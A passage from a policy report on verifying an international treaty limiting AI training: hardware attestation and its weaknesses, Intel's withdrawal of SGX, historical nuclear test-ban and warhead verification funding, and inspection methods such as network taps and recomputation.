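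These writers disagree less than it seems, because they consider different threats. When OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried out confidential evaluation, all three wanted it to work, and none had a reason to break into the servers. Baker and colleagues ask what would stop a state determined to hide a violation. The imagined treaty has to stop such a state, and the 2025 findings support the sceptics' doubts that it could. If university teams can defeat these protections, a government that owns the machines presumably can too, so a ban on training should not depend on attestation alone.

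Attestation can still serve as one layer among several. Suppose it would expose a violation half the time, and power meters would independently do the same. Together they would catch it 75% of the time. The benefit is smaller if one act can defeat both, for example if the people who open the servers can also reach the meters. Baker and colleagues' plan for six largely independent layers depends on avoiding such overlaps.

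Starting early also carries a political risk. Governments that have announced a working verification system may be reluctant to admit that it needs replacing, and the inspected party would have little reason to push them to. An early agreement could reduce this risk by using attestation only for claims where a false report would do limited harm, such as which model a company used in an evaluation.

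Harack's proposed neutral data centre would change the threat model. Each state would run its AI at home, on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments to the data it used. Later, the inspected state would bring selected data to a building that both sides guard. The commitments would show that this was the data originally used, and the agreed tests would run there. Neither side could open a machine without the other noticing, so secure hardware would face threats much closer to those it was designed for. But undeclared work would never reach the neutral building, so finding it would still require other evidence.

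### What would close the gap, and who would buy it

A *tamper-evident enclosure* around the server, which records or reveals any attempt to open it, could provide some of the missing security. It raises the chance that an attack on the hardware leads to detection, which Cankaya calls *p*. That chance may otherwise be close to zero when a state works undisturbed in its own building. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes research by Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute on detecting tampering from the physical properties of the hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, someone still has to design and manufacture suitable server enclosures. They also suggest security cameras and regular inspections of a random sample of enclosures.

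Banks already buy small tamper-resistant boxes to guard the keys for card payments, so part of this technology has a market. An AI server is harder to seal because it needs heavy cooling and frequent repairs. If a data centre had 1,250 servers and one in twenty needed opening each year (again an invented rate), inspectors would have to attend about 60 openings a year. Few cloud customers would pay for those inspections. ANSSI tells customers who fear a physical attack by their provider to choose a provider they trust or to use their own hardware in a guarded building. Either is simpler than sealing someone else's servers. The most likely buyers of sealed servers are AI developers who rent data centres abroad and fear that their model weights will be stolen.

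Joint control of the signing keys would address the problem of the chip maker's nationality. For example, each report could require two signatures, one from the chip and one from a small device inside the enclosure, supplied by the inspecting party and examined by both sides. A forger would then have to defeat both the chip and the device. The device could attest only to what it can observe, so it would have to measure the server's software directly instead of repeating what the chip reports.

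Commercial demand does not extend to sharing control of a chip's signing keys with a rival, because ordinary customers have no reason to want that. Some customers already use an independent key-release service for their data, and European governments that worry about American control might also want a say over the signing keys, but they would want that control for themselves. Chip makers would probably resist sharing control too, because a second party with a veto could delay urgent security updates.

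Another approach is to make the chips easier to inspect. Nvidia leaves much of its system undocumented, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) identifies only one open-source part, a piece of driver software. Baker and colleagues want openly published and thoroughly vetted designs for the security features, which chip makers would then have to adopt. Because the factory might have built something other than the published design, they also want a method for comparing a scan of a finished chip with its design.

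Blockchain companies may be the commercial buyers whose needs are closest to those of a treaty. Some of their networks rely on TEEs in machines that belong to strangers, who could profit from a false report. At the AViD workshop, Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for Ethereum, discussed open hardware that outsiders could examine for vulnerabilities. Cloud companies also support open designs for small security chips. Neither group needs Nvidia to publish the design of a whole GPU, and doing so would help Nvidia's competitors. A separate security chip that both states can inspect is a more realistic goal, although it would have the same limits as the second signing device.

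Adversarial testing has the most buyers. Companies that sell private AI services pay for outside reviews, and ANSSI cites the security firm Trail of Bits's 2025 review of WhatsApp's Private Processing. Hardware gets less outside scrutiny. Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that chip makers rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Intel itself found all 21 of its 2024 hardware vulnerabilities. Nvidia had no programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws, and companies with one seldom offered more than $100,000. According to ANSSI, the main certification scheme for secure products had no standard for this kind of remote computing.

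Commercial tests also tend to follow the commercial threat model. A cloud customer wants to know whether a rogue administrator can read its data and has little reason to fund a year-long attack by a team that owns the machine. A funder interested in verification could pay for such an attack, but the vendors' replies in 2025 suggest that vendors might not act on the results. The funder would also need an agreement with someone able to fix the hardware, or need to test equipment whose designers accepted the treaty's threat model from the start.

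## Dependence on vendors' product plans and Intel's withdrawal of SGX from client processors

An agreement that relies on a chip's security features also relies on the manufacturer continuing to offer and maintain them. Intel dropped Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early TEE, from new PC processors after about five years, and later closed the service that checked whether older chips' reports were genuine.

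### What SGX customers lost

SGX lets a program keep selected code and data in an *enclave*, a region of memory that the processor protects from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel first released SGX in its sixth-generation Core processors. These went on sale in August 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Retires 6th-Generation Skylake CPUs*.

Intel's tenth generation of PC processors was the last to offer SGX, and the datasheet for the twelfth lists it among technologies that are "no longer supported" (Intel, 2025). Intel kept SGX in its server chips. In *Rising to the Challenge*, Rao, an Intel vice president, promised SGX on future Xeon server processors and described work on them as "full steam ahead".

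Intel probably didn't have to redesign its chips to remove SGX from its client processors. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the same hardware identifier for the eleventh-generation desktop Core processors and the Xeon E-2300 server processors, which suggests a shared design. Rao names the E-2300 among the chips that offer SGX. A manufacturer can apparently withdraw a feature from one group of customers while still selling it to another.

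Player software on Windows PCs needed SGX to decrypt the copy-protected films on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Intel confirms that its eleventh-generation and newer processors, which lack SGX, cannot play these discs, though ordinary Blu-ray discs still work. In *11th gen cpu why no SGX?*, a customer, alexcoluzzi32, wanted to build a PC solely to watch such films and asked what had replaced SGX. Intel's support staff replied that the discs would not play and that they couldn't comment on product decisions.

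CyberLink, which makes the player PowerDVD, warned that new versions of Intel's drivers and firmware might also remove SGX support from older chips that still had it. According to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*, the company suggested staying on seventh- to tenth-generation processors, avoiding Windows 11 and not updating Intel's drivers. Following that advice would keep Ultra HD Blu-rays playing but could mean missing security fixes, a risk that a data centre under a treaty could not reasonably accept.

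Customers also could not switch to another manufacturer, because the rules for playing the discs on a PC required SGX by name and, as CDRinfo points out, AMD's processors do not support it. If the rules had instead described the protection that film studios wanted, another company might have built a chip that provided it.

### The end of Intel's attestation service

SGX on PCs used an attestation method called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each processor had its own signing key, but the key belonged to a group, so an outside party could verify that a signature came from a genuine Intel chip without learning which one. To do this, the outside party sent the signature to a web service that Intel ran.

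Intel limited access to the service's test environment in September 2024 and shut down the whole service on April 2, 2025. Enclaves on older PCs could still run, but programs that relied on EPID could no longer get Intel's confirmation that an enclave was genuine. Earlier, in 2017, Intel had given developers about ten months to move to a new version of the service before all requests to the old one began to fail.

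Data-centre customers had already moved to a newer method that depends less on Intel. They can run their own checking service with Intel's open-source software, and Intel says they preferred this method because it gave them more control. Commercial demand therefore pushed the technology in a direction that also helps a treaty, since an inspecting party would want to check reports on its own computers. However, customers still depend on Intel for the chips' certificates and for the reference data used to judge whether the chips' security is up to date.

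The newer method also has deadlines. Intel (2026) expects to end updates for the Windows versions of its SGX software by the end of 2026, while the Linux versions continue. Intel has also postponed a deadline, extending the life of older interfaces to its certificate service by six months, to April 30, 2026 (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*).

### Why a vendor drops a feature

Rao says briefly that Intel removed SGX from PCs to focus on "purpose-built security technologies" that suited its PC partners and their uses. For the attestation service, Intel explained that many of the products using it were no longer supported, and that it wanted to concentrate on newer products, which used only the other method.

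CDRinfo calls security flaws the likely reason Intel removed SGX from PC processors, and Wccftech's *Intel Rocket Lake & Alder Lake CPUs are incapable of playing Blu-ray* calls them a possible one. But flaws alone don't explain why Intel kept SGX on servers, where customers had more valuable data to protect. A more plausible explanation is that fixing the flaws was worth the expense only where enough customers used SGX. Rao lists cloud providers, an insurer and a hospital research centre among those using it on servers. A customer posting as X99 could think of only two or three desktop programs that used it. One person's impression is weak evidence of low use, though it fits what Intel did.

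This example uses invented numbers to show how a manufacturer might weigh the decision. Suppose supporting the feature costs $20 million a year in each market. The company sells 100 million PC processors a year at a profit of $50 each, and one buyer in 10,000 would go elsewhere without the feature. Dropping it would save $20 million and lose $500,000 in profit. The company also sells 5 million server processors a year at a profit of $1,000 each, and one buyer in 100 needs the feature. Dropping it there would also save $20 million but lose $50 million in profit.

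The parties to a treaty would be small customers on this scale. Two data centres with 10,000 GPUs each would need about 5,000 main processors, assuming eight GPUs and two processors per server. The manufacturer would make $5 million in profit each time the states replaced their machines. Supporting the feature for one year would cost far more than that, so the states' purchases alone would not keep it on sale.

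Server customers can't count on a fixed plan either. Intel says it has "currently no plans" to drop SGX from the Xeon Scalable processors that support it, which commits it to little. Intel has also dropped a planned line of server chips, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Cancels its Mainstream Next-Gen Xeon Server Processors*.

### Chip generations and a long agreement

The first SGX processors went out of production and out of support in stages.

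| Event | Date | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the sixth-generation Core processors | August 2015 | 0 |
| Last shipment | March 2020 | 4.6 |
| Last functional and security updates | September 2022 | 7.1 |
| End of the EPID attestation service | April 2025 | 9.7 |

The end date for updates comes from Intel's *End of Servicing Update for Skylake Products*, which also covers the Xeon E3 v5, a line of small server processors from the same generation. A data centre that bought one of these processors four years after launch and planned to use it for six years would have had about three years with updates and three without.

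Attestation needs continual updates to remain reliable. When researchers find a flaw, Intel issues a fix and new reference data that lets an outside party check whether a machine has installed it. Intel's guidance lists five such rounds between February 2024 and February 2026, though no single chip needed every fix. Intel warns that it may not evaluate whether a new flaw affects chips it no longer supports. If it doesn't, an inspecting party would receive valid signatures from a machine that nobody had checked for that flaw.

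A 15-year agreement would outlast several generations of hardware. If the states replaced their machines every six years, they would need three sets, and each new set might require new software, new reference values and further talks about what evidence is acceptable. AI chips also change faster than most other data-centre equipment. If a new GPU generation came out every two years, seven or eight would appear during the agreement, and the states would depend on vendors to keep the features they needed in each one they bought.

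Supply can also end for legal reasons. In August 2026 Intel (2026) announced that it would stop shipping many processors to the European Union and its close trading partners after November 2027, because the chips lack a declaration that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires. They include the Gold 6330 and other third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, a family that supports SGX. Customers elsewhere can still buy them. If a similar law applied in only one of the two treaty states, that state could run out of replacement parts while the other continued to receive them.

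### Whether open-source provers carry the same risk

Data centres covered by a treaty could go on producing proofs even if Succinct or Axiom shut down. A company can't take back prover code that others have copied under an open licence. The code also runs on ordinary GPUs, and checking a proof requires no certificate or online service from the company that wrote the prover.

Users of a proof system could lose the people who maintain its code. When Succinct replaced its proof system in 2025, a customer who had paid for an audit of the old one had to choose between getting a new audit and staying on the old software, which might soon get less attention. Anthropic does not maintain FlashProve, so anyone who adopts it has to plan for maintenance from the first day.

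Staying with an old version is risky because cryptographers continue to find weaknesses. If nobody had maintained a prover after October 2025, its settings would not have reflected that November's results on proof security, but any qualified team could have changed them. If five specialists cost $400,000 a year each (an invented figure), a funder could maintain an abandoned prover for $2 million a year. No outside team could have maintained SGX, because the chips accept only firmware that Intel has signed.

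The blockchain firm Phala ended its use of SGX more abruptly. It shut down all its SGX machines in response to WireTap, one of the physical attacks that researchers published in 2025. It moved to Nvidia's confidential computing and Intel's newer TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The network kept running, but people who had bought SGX machines to earn money on it could no longer join. A treaty would need rules for a sudden change like this, including what evidence the parties accept while they wait for new hardware.

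### Ways to protect an agreement

The states could pay the manufacturer for a long support contract that covers security fixes, certificates and spare parts. Intel says that its published support dates do not change existing contractual rights, so a contract with later dates should hold. If patching one old generation cost $5 million a year (again an invented figure), eight extra years would cost $40 million, or about 7% of the price of 20,000 GPUs at $30,000 each. That would leave little room under Cankaya's 10% limit for the rest of the verification system. The contract could still fail if the company went bankrupt or its government forbade it to serve the other state, and any damages a court awarded would not fix the chips.

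*Escrow* means that a trusted third party holds the firmware's source code, the chip's design documents and the key that signs updates, and releases them if the manufacturer stops its support. Storing them costs little, but the manufacturer would probably charge far more for its consent, because a leak could harm all its other customers. Anyone who stole the signing key could also install firmware that produces false reports. Splitting the key between the two states would reduce that danger but could delay urgent fixes. The documents also don't replace experienced engineers or a factory, so a team might learn to patch the firmware from them but could not easily make more chips.

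A second supplier lets the states switch if the first changes its plans. Intel has previewed support for AMD's server TEE in its newer attestation service, so one service can already check chips from both companies, although Intel runs it. The states would have to adapt, test and audit their software for both kinds of chip, which could nearly double some of those costs. A second supplier helps less if both products share a weakness, as Intel's and AMD's did in the 2025 attacks. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are also all American, so a single US government order could cut off all three.

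Planned changes and emergencies are both easier to handle if a design can move between kinds of hardware. A program written for SGX usually has to separate its protected part from the rest, and that work is of little use on AMD's chips. Software that runs in an ordinary virtual machine needs fewer changes to move between Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, and common standards for attestation reports would reduce them further. However, both sides have more software to inspect, because the protected area contains a whole operating system.

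The agreement's text should also work with more than one vendor's products. For example, it could require servers to report a hash of the model they have loaded, signed with a key the operator cannot extract, without naming a product that does this. The states would then need a joint technical body to decide which products qualify, and each state could use that body to delay a replacement it disliked. This approach would still fail if every manufacturer dropped the feature at once, which could happen if cloud customers stopped asking for it. A separate security device commissioned by the states would reduce that risk, but they would have to pay for all of its development and maintenance.

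## How states paid for arms control verification technology

States have previously commissioned equipment for verifying nuclear arms control. No company had a reason to buy a worldwide network for detecting secret nuclear tests, or a device for confirming that a closed container holds a warhead. Governments funded most of this work, and foundations funded a small part. The money produced systems that states have used for decades, as well as prototypes that have never been used under a treaty.

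### Vela and the underground tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests on October 31, 1958. According to *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the United States intended to sign a treaty only if an effective control system could police it. Ten months into the talks, the Department of Defense started Vela, a programme to detect foreign nuclear explosions, and gave it to ARPA, its advanced research agency, now called DARPA. Vela developed satellites to watch for explosions in space and the atmosphere, and seismic stations to pick up vibrations from underground tests.

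Seismologists had to detect small explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes. One way was to look at higher frequencies than they normally used for earthquakes. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces two traces that an array of seismometers in Norway recorded at the same time in 1979. The trace between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz shows a distant earthquake. The trace between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz shows a sharp spike from a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan. Someone who looked only at the lower frequencies could have missed the test.

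The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, including the cost of building and running large arrays. ARPA's seismic budgets from 1970 to 1987 total another $262 million. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation. The yearly budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then recovered to $18 million by 1982.

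In 1963 the three states banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Defense Media Network quotes Tether, a former DARPA director, as saying that the United States signed "only because of Vela Hotel", the satellite part of the programme. Tether was praising his own agency. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the first satellites were launched after the signing, so negotiators could at most have relied on the expectation that they would work.

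Underground tests remained legal. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make the seismic signal 300 times weaker by testing in huge, deep caverns, which von Hippel and colleagues call an exaggeration. Better seismology could answer that claim but not settle the dispute over how many on-site inspections to allow.

### The private stations of 1986

The Soviet position on foreign access changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who halted Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985. President Reagan had no interest in joining the moratorium. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told von Hippel that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy.

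On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban.

NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), and estimated its first-year costs at $2.4 million. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that more than 100 individuals also gave money, that the Soviet Union would share the total cost, and that the Scripps Institution of Oceanography would lend the first instruments.

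American seismologists began work on the first station on July 9, six weeks after the signing. On the same day, the Soviet leadership formally endorsed the scientists' agreement in a decision titled *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The privately funded project moved this fast partly because others had already trained the seismologists and bought the instruments. It cost about a sixth of ARPA's seismic budget for that year.

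The American government was less welcoming and would let the Soviet team visit the Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of an American device for measuring explosions. Soviet seismologists did not get to Nevada until 1988. NRDC also reported quiet help from officials and was interested in handing the project over to the government.

In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest tests for a year, and NRDC believed that its project had swayed some moderate members. Congress dropped the measure that autumn. A 1992 law halted American tests and required talks on a complete ban, and those talks produced a treaty in 1996. Much of this history comes from people who took part. The Russian authors Amramina and Pilipenko also credit the project with restarting stalled talks. But the Soviet moratorium came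 before the stations, and the Cold War ended before the American law, so it is hard to say how much difference the stations made. They did show that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments near its test site.

The stations were also useful to ordinary seismology. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, the team built them to the specifications of a planned global network for earthquake research. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a later American grant for work on the stations' data.

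### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also bans underground tests, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia (which withdrew its ratification in 2023), according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

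States have built most of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network anyway. The CTBTO, which runs the network, plans 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and had installed 301 of the stations by June 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). The stations record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. According to the National Science Foundation (1996), the seismic part should detect an explosion of about one kiloton and locate it to within 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a square about 32 kilometres on each side.

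The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty built on research done before the treaty. In the early 1990s, ARPA spent most of its remaining seismic budget on a prototype of the centre that would process data from the network's stations. ARPA's role in the research ended in 1996, when the treaty opened for signature.

Formally, states may use the network's data to judge compliance only after the treaty enters into force. But the network already works, and it has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to CTBTO (2026). This is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a small test that a state tried to hide. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. The network can't explain all of this decline, because the United States had stopped testing before the treaty created it.

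Even states that reject the treaty's obligations have kept supporting the network. After withdrawing its ratification, Russia opened another station, which brought its total to 32, according to 24sata's *Rusija napustila UN-ovu nuklearnu agenciju, nastavlja suradnju*. The network's civilian uses may help sustain this support, because a government that doubts the treaty may still want tsunami warnings. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* mentions tsunami warnings, earthquake monitoring, and research on whale migration and monsoon rains.

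Running costs continue after construction ends. Member states pay annual dues, which the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes as a legally binding obligation. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reported that in August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about late payments and a budget with "zero nominal growth". If prices rose 3% a year, a budget frozen in cash terms would lose about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years.

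The international chemical weapons inspectorate was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year. Even when members are legally required to pay, an inspectorate that depends on one large member can run short of money because of that member's politics.

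### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a nuclear warhead need to know that it is real. The host can't let them examine it closely, because the warhead's design is secret and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping other states to build nuclear weapons. An AI developer has a similar problem when it has to prove something about a model without handing over the weights.

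American researchers studied this problem in Project Cloud Gap, which ran from 1963 to 1967. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) reports that they concluded inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about a warhead's design to be confident that it was genuine. The problem was still open in 1987, when the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of Soviet and American missiles but not their warheads. According to von Hippel and colleagues, a Reagan administration official explained that verifying the warheads' destruction would be too intrusive.

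An *information barrier* is a device that measures a secret object and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Britain and Norway began to develop one together in 2007, and their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how it works. Plutonium emits gamma rays at energies that reveal which isotopes it contains, but a host may want to keep the exact mixture secret. The device measures the rays, estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, and shows only whether the ratio meets a threshold both sides have agreed on.

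The team built the electronics from standard commercial parts and wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to check. In 2012 they tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then changed it to make the results more accurate.

The harder problem was getting both sides to trust the device. The host has to be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged it to give a passing result. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors and the British played a host that put security first. The host would not provide plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals would hold or whether the host could fake the radiation measurement, and they left with an incomplete understanding of the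 site.

The project ended in 2016, when the team published the complete design. The team had stressed that the device was a research tool and would be hard to use in real inspections. Inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, used fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that a radiation source was absent.

Britain did much more of its warhead research with the United States, beginning in 2000. The two countries' laboratories could work in depth because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified weapons information (US Department of Energy, 2017). In 2011 they practised dismantling a realistic mock-up that contained real fissile material. But allies who share weapons secrets avoid the hardest part of the problem, so their results may not apply to rivals.

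Plant estimates Britain's budget for this research at £2–3 million a year. The country's nuclear weapons programme was due to cost more than £40 billion over a decade, so verification research received less than 0.1% as much. (Plant says less than 0.01%, which doesn't match his own figures.) He concludes that for most of its life the research programme served diplomacy more than technical progress. Participants in a two-week exercise with the United States, Norway and Sweden in 2017 praised it highly, but he doubted that Britain could afford to repeat it.

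Other methods passed their tests but were not included in a treaty. *Nuclear archaeology* estimates how much plutonium a reactor has made. Neutrons in the reactor slowly change trace elements in its graphite, so a graphite sample shows how heavily the reactor was used. An American national laboratory found the method accurate, but von Hippel and colleagues write that no arms control agreement has yet included it.

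### Timing, stable funding and access

| Case | Who paid | Known spending | When the work began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela | US government | $464 million on seismology by 1987 | 1959, during talks | Supported the 1963 treaty and prepared for the 1996 one |
| 1986 stations | Foundations, individuals and the Soviet side | $2.4 million for NRDC's first year | During a Soviet moratorium | Demonstrated that monitoring was possible |
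| Test-ban network | Member states | Annual dues | After the 1996 treaty, using earlier research | Operates although the treaty is not in force |
| British warhead research | British government, with American and Norwegian partners | About £2–3 million a year in Britain | 2000, with no treaty under negotiation | Prototypes and exercises |

The tools that states later used came from work that began during negotiations, during a moratorium or after a treaty was signed. These four cases can't establish that the timing mattered, since governments also spend more when they expect an agreement. But Norway and the United Kingdom give a technical reason why it might have. Equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may take too long to set up or may break a site's safety rules, and nobody can list all the ways to cheat until the inspection procedures exist. Early research is still valuable,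 because without it the builders of the test-ban network would have had far less to start from.

Stable funding also mattered. In the 1990s, a US Air Force programme issued 57 grants or contracts for university research on test monitoring. Its budget was in doubt every year, and the National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. AI verification has very few specialists to lose, and they could easily find other work.

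National laboratories did much of the warhead verification research because they had the plutonium, the secure buildings and the staff with security clearances. In AI, private companies have most of the equivalent resources. A government laboratory would need to buy or borrow many current chips and would also need realistic models to run on them.

### How far computing resembles nuclear weapons

AI verification has more in common with inspecting warheads than with monitoring nuclear tests, which has been more successful. An underground explosion sends seismic waves across borders, so other states can detect it without the host's permission. A data centre's heat and power use may show from outside that it is busy, but they are much less useful for telling whether it is training a model or serving customers. To find out, inspectors need instruments that both sides trust and access to a guarded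 building. Despite six decades of research on warheads, no treaty yet uses such instruments to confirm that an object is a warhead. Part of the reason is political, since the nuclear powers have not agreed to dismantle warheads under inspection.

The physics of nuclear material also stays the same. Plutonium-239 emitted the same gamma rays when the British and Norwegian team finished its work in 2016 as when it started in 2007, but each new generation of AI chips could change the power patterns that a detector had learned. Cheating is also easier with AI, because a data centre's operator can change its power pattern with software and try again the next day, whereas muffling a nuclear test requires a huge cavern.

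Commercial suppliers partly make up for these disadvantages. Inspectors can buy power meters and network equipment instead of inventing them, as the British and Norwegian team bought its electronics. A market can also make an agreement easier to accept. From 1993 to 2013, American power companies bought fuel made from 500 tons of Soviet weapons uranium. The sales brought in roughly $17 billion, and the agreement let the United States monitor the process that made the uranium unusable in weapons. Under a limit on AI training, a state could similarly earn money by using its chips to serve customers.

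The Institute for Progress wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to set up research programmes for AI verification. Vela's researchers had 37 years to prepare for a complete test ban, and researchers in an AI programme may have far less time. They could save time by starting with the parts of arms control research that don't depend on the technology, such as how two sides examine a device together, how they keep it under joint control afterwards, and what a host has to disclose before an inspection can work.

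## AI inspection methods that have no commercial buyer

The main ways to inspect an AI data centre from inside are network taps, recomputation, power meters and other analogue sensors, and memory challenges. Companies already sell much of the hardware, but not in a form that two rival states could both rely on.

Baker and colleagues place most of these tools in a plan with six layers of evidence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could show compliance on its own.

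| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Reports that the chips sign | Untrusted suppliers and flaws that nobody can repair |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors with recomputation | Power use and other measurements, compared with re-run work | Imprecise, and the checks need trusted computers |
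| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other states can't easily check it |

The last three need little new technology, so states could use them soonest. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a project of that size would have many people who could report a violation. A state could respond by using a small, closely watched team, which will become more practical as AI takes over more of the research. Verification would then have to rely more on the technical layers.

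### Network taps with committed records

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On a fibre-optic link, it can be as simple as two glass strands fused together, so that some of the light takes a second path. Both sides can examine such a part under a microscope. In Cankaya's design, the tap feeds a small device that belongs to the inspecting party, and the process has four steps:

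1. The device divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. It does not interpret the contents.
2. The hashes leave the building over a fibre that both sides can watch. The inspected party computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the device sent anything else.
3. The inspected party stores the traffic, along with a list of what each stretch contains, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
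4. Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random. The inspected party has to produce the matching traffic for examination inside its own building, and it fails the check if it can't.

The inspecting party receives only hashes and, after each examination, a short verdict. A rigged device could still hide a message in the timing or shape of its light pulses. To prevent this, the inspected party can retransmit the signal with its own equipment, while the inspecting party checks that the hashes arrive unchanged. Both sides then have to trust the wiring and the people who guard it, but not each other's chips.

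In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya explains that taps on the links between racks miss any traffic that stays inside a rack. For inference, he would therefore record the requests and answers that enter and leave groups of a few hundred chips. Monitoring a training run would require drawing the boundary around a much larger group or tapping far busier links.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a blunter option of limiting how much data can cross the boundary. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow outside connection could answer text requests but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run, though it could still train a small model by itself.

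Nobody appears to have built a complete tap of this kind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) provides a specification and estimates how much storage the records would need. The closest working hardware comes from network security, where researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial switch to remove hidden messages from the headers and timing of packets. Cankaya would prefer fixed circuits, which are harder to attack than a programmable switch, but he says nobody has made that version.

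The costs are also uncertain, because researchers don't know what mix of traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the traffic from customers' requests. The hardware company Amodo is studying whether simple fibre splitters work at the speeds of current AI links.

Commercial progress on confidential computing also makes it harder to inspect traffic with a tap. Baker and colleagues point out that a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Cloud customers have been paying to keep their traffic encrypted and the keys secret, and Nvidia's Rubin racks now encrypt every link between chips. Inspectors could not interpret data from a tap inside such a rack unless the operator could later produce the keys.

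### Recomputation and results that differ

A tap can record a request and its answer, but it can't show that the approved model produced the answer. Inspectors can check this by recomputing the answer, but they need the approved weights, the operator's declared settings and computers they trust.

The inspected party also has to trust those computers, because they handle its weights and its customers' data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid needing it by putting at least three small clusters in the inspected party's building. Each side trusts one cluster, and a third party trusts another. All the clusters re-run the same sample, and a result leaves the building only if they agree. He thinks the installation might fit in three racks.

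A state may also have to re-run the work on chips it distrusts, because no other hardware can handle the calculation. In that case, a small trusted device gives the chips the request but withholds the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't copy the answer it is supposed to confirm.

Rounding can make honest results differ, as it does for proofs. Cankaya proposes recording everything that determines the order in which the chips add numbers: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size (how many requests a chip processes together). Only the batch size changes while a service runs, so the operator needs to log only one extra number per step. He reports that he used this information to exactly reproduce the results of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. His simulation was a proof of concept that he hadn't optimised for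 speed.

Other researchers accept small differences and test whether rounding alone could explain them. Cankaya cites DiFR, a method that checks a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it again token by token. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented another prototype for handling results that vary at the workshop. A statistical test is easier to run than an exact one, but an operator could hide some information in the differences it allows.

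One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition depends on every piece of software in the data centre, much of it closed-source, and that any update could break repeatability. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. He added that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its V4 inference code fully repeatable, and that developers have their own reason to do this, since repeatability makes training more stable. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before.

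A dishonest operator could also attack the re-run itself. Baker and colleagues describe code that loads stored results instead of calculating them, so it reproduces the declared answer every time. They list reliable tests for such code among the field's unsolved problems.

### What a random sample can catch

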